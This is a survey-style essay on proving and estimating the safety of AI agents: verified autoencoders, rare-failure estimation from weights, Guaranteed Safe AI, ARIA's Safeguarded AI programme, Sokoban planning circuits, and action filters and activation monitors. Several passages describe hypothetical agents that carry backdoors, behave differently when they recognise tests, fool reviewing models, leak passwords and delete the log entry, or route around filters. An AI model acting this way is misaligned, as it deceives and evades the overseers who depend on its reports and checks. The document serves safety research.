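Fine-tuning the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 reduced the proved limit by about 90%. The fine-tuning aimed to keep the whole set of possible errors small, instead of only the errors on particular sentences. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the autoencoder's copies of the original sentences slightly less accurate.

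Even so, the limit was about 50 for the median sentence, while the paraphrases moved each number in the activation by at most about 0.7 from the centre of the box. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value anywhere in the box. The other features might also stay, but an auditor who wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

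These proofs cover one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the verifier would have to show that everything one block of layers can produce fits inside the box for the next block. So far, the boxes come from activations recorded on paraphrases, and at layer 6 they are about five times too small. Enlarging them loosens the proved limit. In a separate test with boxes of equal width in every direction, widening the box fivefold raised the median limit from 95 to about 18,000, even though the team retrained the autoencoder for each width.

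Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, adjusting the boxes, and retraining parts of the language model to make it more robust. They have not yet verified a whole model this way, and GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters.

### Proofs about explanations and proofs about behaviour

A proof that a circuit closely matches the email agent on every email in some set guarantees that the explanation is accurate, but not that the agent is safe. If the agent leaks a password in response to one of those emails, a faithful circuit should reproduce the leak, and the proof would still be correct.

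A safety guarantee needs a second proof, showing that the circuit itself never leaks a password and that its safety margin is larger than any remaining difference between the circuit and the agent.

A verifier that compares an agent with a circuit already has to analyze the whole agent, so it may be able to prove the safety property directly, without the circuit. The circuit would still be useful if one difficult proof that it matches the agent made many later proofs easier, since those could use the smaller circuit. Developers might also use the circuit to find what to fix when a proof fails.

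Both kinds of proof depend on the set of inputs they cover. For an image, a small disturbance can be clearly defined by limiting how much each pixel changes, but emails have no obvious equivalent. A box of activations, which sets a range for each activation, contains points that no email produces, and it can leave out an email that makes the same request in very different words.

Even a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for something dangerous, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. A transcoder can stay within its error limit while omitting any signal that changes the layer's output by less than $\delta$. It can also reproduce a dangerous signal by combining several features with harmless labels, because the proof covers only the arithmetic, not the labels.

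Even an error of zero would not rule out a missing feature. Suppose the agent has a backdoor, and no input in the verified set activates the part of the agent's network that detects the backdoor's trigger. A replacement network with no feature for the trigger could then match the agent perfectly on the whole set.

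## Whether mechanisms can give the probability of rare failures

Nobody can yet prove that a whole language model meets a specification on every input, so some researchers want to estimate how often it fails instead. Testing does this easily when failures are common. Rare failures are harder to measure, but they still matter because a deployed agent may process far more inputs than anyone can test.

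If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, or 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 tests. The test results would probably look the same whether the true rate were 1 in a million or zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when the probability is far below $1/n$, the sample average is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

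The limit also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a certain phrase, found in one ordinary email in a million, makes the email agent leak a password. A test on 10,000 ordinary emails has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, but an attacker who learns it can put it in every email they send.

### Multiplying instead of counting

The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. Its basic tool is the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalise in 2022. The estimate treats two quantities as independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related, and it can be revised if someone finds such a reason. A chain of these assumptions is called a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it reasons from the network's structure, but a better argument can overturn its conclusion.

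The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

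A heuristic argument can also work where a proof seems out of reach, as with the agent that leaks a password only if a cryptographic function gives one particular code for an email. Wu and Hilton note that for the function SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate the probability of getting that code by treating the output as random. There are $2^{256}$ possible codes, so the estimate is about $10^{-77}$. The estimate would be the same if an attacker had picked the code by running the function on an email they had written, even though that email would then trigger the leak every time.

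### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating low probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random text in eight ways, for example by drawing English words or hexadecimal characters one at a time. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose up to 256 such tokens for each model and type of text, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

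Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely, then correct for the change by weighting each input. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution counts as a thousandth each time it appears. One method changes the frequency of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

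Two other methods don't need to find such an input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation just before the final matrix into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are also independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any run, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that produce the target.

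If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the error score is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate that is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high scores roughly 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
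| Search, one token at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Recombining activations beat guessing but did worse on average than both kinds of search. It still did worse when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, so they blamed the presumption of independence. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend closely on each other. If $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $b = a^2$, their correlation is zero. But $a = 1$ never occurs with $b = 0$, while recombining values from different runs would give that pair a probability of 1 in 9.

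All the scores in the table somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Some methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows estimates of zero, and found that recombining activations tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

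Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into stages. If one in ten of the activations that reach each stage gets past it, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. The staged method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. Recombining activations did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because the method may count activations that no text can produce.

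### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Center has since moved to simpler networks and a bolder conjecture, as Jacob Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The matching sampling principle holds that for every kind of network there is a "mechanistic" estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if it receives a suitable explanation $\pi$ of the network. In its first version, the principle requires

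$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)],$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and the estimator may take about as long as running those samples would. The explanation can't be much larger than the network.

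This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. The Center's final version therefore tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the network and averages its error over them.

The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator must give $100/2^n$, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the unchecked inputs until there is an explanation of why they should also produce 1. This strictness is useful if an agent might behave well only when it recognises a test.

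An example illustrates why one might expect such an estimator to do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time according to a simple argument, but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The Center argues that a gap this large can't be a coincidence, so an explanation can identify its source. The explanation might show that only the first 10 bits matter, in which case the estimator could get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 settings of those bits.

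The explanation does not have to make sense to people. It may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, so this approach could give the probability of a failure without helping anyone understand the failure. The approach also rests on an extremely ambitious conjecture, which implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play.

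### A calculation for random networks

The Center has established a version of this for wide networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks made only of MLP layers, whose inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running any inputs through it:

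1. Choose how much detail to track. The algorithm describes each layer's activations with statistics called cumulants, up to some order $K$. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.
2. Start with the inputs. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
3. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
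4. At each ReLU, approximate the function with polynomials and use these to estimate the new cumulants, leaving out terms that should be small.
5. After the last layer, report the estimated averages.

For a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ from two of the inputs, the sum has a variance of 2, and a standard formula gives an average output of $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.56. Later layers are harder because the outputs of a ReLU don't follow a bell curve. But each neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of these outputs with random weights, and such sums nearly follow a bell curve. The higher cumulants correct for much of the remaining difference.

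The covariance of two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network of width $n$, so terms that multiply several covariances become tiny. A neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, so step 4 of the algorithm has to separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When the team removed this correction and a smaller one, the estimates no longer improved with width.

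Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling needs $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and values of $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

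The team also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a check on whether a value exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. With that much computation, sampling did worse than guessing zero once the probability fell below 1 in 5,695. For these networks, then, a calculation from the weights can estimate failure rates that are too low for testing to measure.

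In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Center reports that its mechanistic estimates also matched sampling on random problems other than neural networks, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited the public to improve on these results using any method that stayed within a fixed amount of computation. The Center acknowledged that its own methods break down in deeper networks, but said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

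The results of the first phase, which used random networks of width 256 with 32 layers, went against this expectation. jamesrahenry, who placed 133rd of 311 in the contest, writes that the best documented methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula-based method would have placed only about fifth. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that spread its inputs as evenly as possible over a sphere and scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. It used the same inputs for every network, so the choice of inputs did not depend on any particular network's mechanism.

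The shape of the networks probably mattered a lot. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that their error grows with depth and shrinks with width, roughly as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, which cuts $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64. If they are right, this would make the error about 500 times smaller for $K = 3$. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports reaching about tenth place on this phase's public leaderboard with the Center's method at $K = 3$ and a quarter of the allowed computation.

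### From random weights to a trained model

The Alignment Research Center studies random networks only as a first step in a larger plan, which Michael Winer describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). Developers would detect structure as it forms during a model's training and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would combine the advice with a description of the likely inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to make that probability acceptably low, even if no one had ever seen the catastrophe.

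The results so far are averages over random weights, so we can infer little from them about one trained network. Suppose an estimator is exactly right for all but one in a billion random networks, and off by 1 for the exception. Its mean squared error is only one in a billion. But training selects weights for what they do, not at random, so it could produce the exception.

The Center proposes treating trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, and having a second algorithm build the explanation while the network learns. It believes this algorithm would need at most about as much computation as the training. That might double the cost of a model, which the Center considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

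Winer thinks that watching the training is necessary because a network's weights might hide its algorithm. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently work out how they operate. If weights could hide an algorithm in a similar way, analysing the finished network might be hopeless. So a company could not rely on this method for a model that somebody else had trained, unless it had a record of the training.

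There is little evidence yet that the plan works for trained networks. In 2025 the Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. Winer wrote in 2026 that the Center did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

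### When failures are linked

Suppose the email agent leaks a password only if it misjudges the recipient and also fails to recognise the password, and each mistake happens once in 1,000 emails. If the mistakes are independent, they coincide once in a million emails. If they always happen together, for example because both occur only when an email is in a language the agent reads badly, they coincide once in 1,000. An agent that handles a million emails a day would average one leak a day in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Without more information about how the mistakes are related, the lowest safe upper limit is one leak in 1,000 emails.

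Winer accepts that heuristic arguments can go badly wrong. The Center responds with what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that when a heuristic estimate is far off, there is a structural reason that can be added to the explanation. Here, adding the language to the explanation would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. But even if the principle is true, an estimator that lacks this piece of the explanation will give one in a million without any warning. A proof would have to allow for the link, but allowing for every worst case also makes proofs about large networks very loose.

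The Center also does not require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. It argues that this is acceptable if the algorithm that writes the explanations is accurate on average over the randomness of training. But a developer with one finished agent would still want to know whether the explanation of that agent is accurate.

### Training against the estimate

Using the estimate as a training target makes its errors more dangerous. For example, 1,000 versions of the email agent might all leak a password once in 10,000 emails, while the estimator is sometimes wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The version with the lowest estimate would seem to leak once in 100,000 emails, but it would actually leak as often as the others. Training searches among far more than 1,000 versions, so it may find much larger errors. Amodei had a similar worry about training models on the results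 of a brain scan.

The Center hopes to prevent this by having the explanation record every fact the model learns, so that a harmful plan that relied on one of those facts would still show up in the estimate. Winer also wants to break the calculation into pieces that are too simple to be deceptive and whose errors are unrelated, so that the errors can't combine to hide a problem. Neither idea has been tried on a model capable of deception.

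Even a perfect estimate depends on the definition of catastrophe. The Center suggests that a group of language models could review each output and flag the catastrophic ones, but acknowledges that a smarter model might learn to fool them. If it did, training would reward it for fooling them.

The Center's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means finding out why results normally look good and raising an alarm when they look good for a different reason. The email agent's log normally shows no leaked passwords because the agent has not leaked any. If the agent leaks one and deletes the entry, the log looks just as clean, but the usual explanation no longer holds. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't "begin to articulate" how it would work. The Center has mostly set the approach aside for now.

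### Which inputs the probability covers

Calculating a failure probability also requires a distribution of inputs. Winer would estimate this distribution from real examples, even though the Center refuses to judge the model from examples. He argues that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. This exception is important for an email agent, because attackers can write to it and will choose their words to make it fail.

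Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be so strict that the model could never meet it by accident. The failure rate would also have to be extremely low. If an agent leaked a password on only one in $10^{20}$ of the roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, an attacker would still have about $10^{27}$ working prompts.

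## Whether a guarantee about a network covers an agent acting in the world

Even if somebody proved that the network inside the email agent gives an acceptable output for every input in some large set, the company would still be running more than a network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it selects and tracks the task between calls. An agent whose harness can run any command on the company's servers is very different from one whose harness can only draft replies, even if the weights are identical.

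### Why the weights might not settle what an agent does

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that much of an agent's thinking will take place outside its network. An agent can write a plan to a file and read it a week later, search the web, or ask another agent. Predicting its actions then requires a model of its surroundings as well as its weights, and of how it learns on the job or reasons about its own thinking, if it does either. Van Duijn and colleagues note that learning at inference time, when people are using the model, plays a growing role. If the email agent saves a note that Dana in accounts likes to receive passwords by text message, it may act differently tomorrow even though its weights haven't changed.

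A second argument relies on computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to go through all the steps leading to it. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Some ecologists think ecosystems are often irreducible, because their many parts keep creating new situations for one another. If advanced agents and their surroundings resemble ecosystems, the quickest way to find out what an agent will do is to run it in exactly the environment it will face, and studying its circuits won't help.

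This second argument is an analogy with biology, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI agents. If it does hold, it limits testing too, because testers can't copy the internet and everyone on it.

### What can be proved without detailed prediction

A safety property can be easy to prove even when detailed prediction is hopeless. Take the rule

$$x_{n+1} = 3.9\,x_n(1-x_n),$$

starting from any number between 0 and 1. Two starting values that differ by one part in a million typically give unrelated results within a few dozen steps, and there is no known shortcut to the thousandth value. But $x(1-x)$ is never more than 1/4 for such numbers, so every later value lies between 0 and 0.975. The proof takes one line and covers any number of steps.

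People who make the irreducibility argument still expect coarse models of AI agents to give reliable predictions of limited scope, just as we can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The disagreement is about whether the properties we need for safety fall within that scope.

Some guarantees about a network probably do cover an agent acting in the world. As long as the weights stay the same, the agent's surroundings can affect the network's output only through its input. A proof that a property holds for every possible input therefore covers every file, web page and attacker, without anyone having to model them. One such property is that the output never contains a password on a given list.

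Few harms are visible in a single output. "Yes, go ahead" could approve a lunch order or a fraudulent payment, depending on the message it answers. A proof about harms like these needs a description of the situation and what happens next.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to a family of approaches that try to supply all of this. The approaches have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A probabilistic version of the claim is

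$$P_W(\varphi \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the agent, $\varphi$ is the specification and $\varepsilon$ is the failure probability that people are willing to accept.

Mechanistic knowledge could help the verifier most directly. The verifier has to prove properties of the network, and an explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof, as it did for the networks that find the largest number. Researchers might also extract an agent's internal model of its surroundings and use it as a starting point for the world model, although this would carry over the agent's mistakes.

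But some designs need little mechanistic knowledge. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a system with a main controller, a monitor that checks it during operation and a backup controller that can take over. The guarantee covers the whole system, so nobody needs to understand how the main controller works if the monitor always switches to the backup in time.

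Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose agent. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI to the methods structural engineers use to model forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances. It argues that Guaranteed Safe AI goes far beyond these methods by adding a formal specification of safety, from which its supporters hope to get very strong proofs.

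Engineers have good equations for how a bridge's steel behaves under load, but nobody has equations for how an employee reacts to a persuasive message, which the email agent's world model would need. The model can also leave something out. Suppose it assumes that information leaves the company only through the mail server. If the agent writes a password into a shared calendar that outsiders can read, the password leaks even though the proof is still correct under the model's assumptions.

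A world model can avoid part of this problem by allowing for ignorance. For example, it can let an employee do anything instead of predicting what the employee will do. The proof then holds whatever the employee does, but there may be nothing useful left to prove, since an employee who can do anything can leak the password without the agent's help. Ammann mentions a specification that would handle this case by limiting how much more likely harm can be than if the system did nothing. This requires a world model good enough to predict what would happen without the system's actions.

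In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. When language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 25% to 34% of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. Wrong translations are usually still grammatical, so a verifier can end up proving the wrong property.

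These mistakes can be hard to spot. A rule might require the agent to authenticate a customer before it reads that customer's data. If the formula only requires some authentication before each read, the agent can authenticate one customer once and then read every customer's data without violating the formula.

### A million actions

Even with a good world model, a small chance of failure can become a large one over a long task. If each action fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ actions is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a failure rate of 1 in a million per action, this gives:

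| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

To keep the chance of a failure over a million actions to 1%, an agent's failure rate per action has to be about 1 in 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million test trials without a failure.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, which can lower the chance that a particular task goes wrong. For example, an agent might take a million actions per task and fail on an average of one action in a million. If the failures come in batches of 1,000, perhaps because the agent misunderstands one long conversation, only about 0.1% of tasks go wrong. But a developer who doesn't know how the failures are linked has to add up the failure probabilities of all the actions in a task, which gives an upper limit of 100%.

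A mistake can also take the agent somewhere the analysis does not cover. Suppose that one action in a million does this, and that every later action in the task may then be bad. In a task of $T$ actions, the expected number of bad actions is about $pT^2/2$ instead of $pT$. For 1,000 actions, it rises from 0.001 to 0.5. A developer can reduce this risk with frequent checks that return the agent to a known state, if such a state exists. (An email can't be unsent.)

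### Small controllers in a closed loop

Some proofs avoid this arithmetic because they cover any number of steps. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft that starts at most 5 metres from the centre line. A verifier proves that, anywhere in this range, each correction removes between 40% and 60% of the distance. The wind adds at most 1 metre per step. After one step the aircraft is at most $0.6 \times 5 + 1 = 4$ metres from the line. This is still within the checked range, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the aircraft never gets more than 5 metres from the line. If the wind could add 3 metres, the limit after one step would be 6 metres, which is outside the checked range, and the argument would fail.

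Proofs like this depend on finding a region that the system cannot leave. Other proofs show that a system settles down by using a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that falls at every step. Ammann notes that finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but that a neural network can learn one and that checking it takes far less work than finding it.

Engineers have proved such results for small, realistic controllers. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer studied neural networks modelled on ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They used verifiers to bound the advice a network could give in each small region of possible encounters, then calculated every way the encounter could develop. Assuming limits on how the aircraft move, they proved safety for networks that advise vertical manoeuvres and for those that advise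 horizontal ones. With looser limits, some encounters were potentially unsafe.

A controller that uses a camera is harder to verify, because the world model must specify which images the camera might produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. They trained a second network to turn the aircraft's position into a plausible image and joined it to the controller. The combined network had only a few inputs, so existing tools could verify it. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, but only for images that the second network can generate, which might not include images with an oil stain or a flock of birds.

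Neither team needed to explain how its controller worked, because the controllers were small enough for verifiers to analyse directly. The situation was also fairly easy to describe, since a few numbers give an aircraft's position and heading. The email agent's situation includes everything it has read and everyone it deals with, and nobody knows which region of possible situations it should stay inside. If interpretability has a role here, it may be to suggest such a region, for example by finding how the agent keeps track of who is allowed to know what.

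### What researchers have found in an agent that plans

The most detailed mechanistic account of a planning agent concerns Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a network trained on the game has an internal plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network extra time to compute. Part of the network's computation therefore depends on taking actions in the game, as the critics of studying weights alone would expect.

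Some of the same researchers then worked out how the network builds its plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations laid over the game board. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. The network fills in these channels as follows:

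1. It marks squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends the marked paths a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights favour straight lines over turns.
3. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few moves, so that another path can form.
4. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

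To test this account, the team stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, and the network's solve rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The team also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels. This worked 86% of the time for the channels that plan the movement of boxes, and more than 98% of the time for those that hold the next action. It worked only 53% of the time for the channels that plan the player's own movement, partly because these have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

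The account also led to a successful prediction in an unfamiliar setting. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the team multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The team found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

This account is about weights, so parts of it apply to every level, unlike an explanation checked on only one prompt. It still guarantees nothing about the agent's behaviour, because the experiments measured averages over sampled levels and the team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. These limits remained even though the game has exact rules and a board the agent can see in full, which made a perfect world model available from the start.

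### The British programme in 2026

Ammann directs a programme, also called Safeguarded AI, for ARIA, a British government research funder. The programme is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that ARIA supports. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

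Both parts of the plan have changed. The programme cancelled its work on training specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the skills the programme had meant to develop. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

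The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI agents produce, such as software, hardware designs and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Proof tools are much better suited to this work than to verifying everything an agent does, because a firewall has a clearer specification and its code doesn't change as it runs. ARIA still lists an active project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents in the world, so it has not abandoned the broader aim. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

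Ammann leaves open how much AI can help with this work, because that depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. A proof checker can catch mistakes in an AI's proofs, but people still have to check the world model and the specification, both of which an AI may have drafted.

### What greater capability changes

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Verifiers already struggle with networks thousands of times smaller than a leading language model. More capable agents also cause problems that better verifiers would not solve.

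Language models are getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team wants monitors that read activations. An agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, writes nothing, yet researchers could read its plan from its activations. This is encouraging for such monitors, but a plan to deceive an auditor will be harder to recognise than a plan to push a box.

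More capable agents are also better at recognising tests. This is a problem for circuit analysis as well as behavioural testing, because an agent may use one circuit on researchers' test prompts and another in what it classifies as real use. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem, so proofs become more necessary as agents become more capable, though they also become harder to produce.

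Developers also update their models, but a small update doesn't always require starting the proof again. If the logit for a safe action always has a large enough lead, the guarantee can still hold after the update, just as it can hold despite the details that an explanation omits. Each further update may reduce the lead, though. Somebody also has to prove how far an update can shift the logits on every input, which may be as hard as the original proof.

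An agent can pass work to a program it has written, which the proof about its network does not cover. For example, if the email agent writes a script that forwards messages overnight, the script's behaviour depends on its code and on the messages that arrive. The British programme intends to verify what agents produce, which would cover such a script if the harness refused to run any program without a proof.

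A more capable agent is also more likely to find the places where a world model is wrong. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task will eventually try one that nobody modelled, even if it intends no harm. The agent's own beliefs about the world can be wrong too. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack test, Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that real targets were simulated.

### Filters and goals

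The easiest guarantee to obtain is about a program that checks the agent's actions, rather than about the network itself. Suppose every message the email agent sends must pass through a short program that blocks the message if it contains a password from the company's list and is going to an outside address. Engineers can prove that the program does this for every possible message. The proof still holds if developers replace the agent with a larger model, if the agent learns something new, or if it tries to leak the passwords, provided the agent can't alter the program or send messages by another route.

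*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification partly because agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It states that proofs cannot remove every risk, but predicts that they will secure a large share of the vulnerable components, at lower cost as AI gets better at writing verified code. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

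Blocking bad actions one at a time does not make a whole task safe. In Sokoban, a filter could refuse any push that puts a box in a corner with no target. This would keep boxes from getting stuck in those corners without anyone needing to understand the agent. The agent could still ruin a level by pushing two boxes side by side against a wall. It could also keep attempting the forbidden push and never finish.

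Dantas and colleagues found something similar in a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to most of the field's main findings, including these, because each comes from only one or two studies in a narrow area. They found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

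A monitor that reads activations might catch plans that a filter on actions misses, such as sending half a password today and half tomorrow. Engineers could prove that the monitor raises an alarm whenever the activations fall in a certain region. The proof would be useful only if plans to leak a password always produce activations in that region, and to show this, they would need to understand how the agent works internally.

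A guarantee about the agent's goals would be much more useful, since it could cover harmful acts that nobody had thought to forbid. It would require defining a goal in terms of something inside the network, which is difficult even for the Sokoban agent. Training penalized that agent slightly for every step, and it does prefer short paths. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this penalty in the path channels. The agent usually picks a short path because the two ends of the plan meet sooner, and the team used this fact to make it choose the longer of two paths. Saying that the agent wants to save steps therefore misdescribes its mechanism, even though it fits the agent's usual behaviour.

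Good goals also don't prevent mistakes. An agent whose goal is to protect passwords may still send one to an impostor. A simple filter would stop this, so a developer would want the filter even with a proof that the agent's goals were good.

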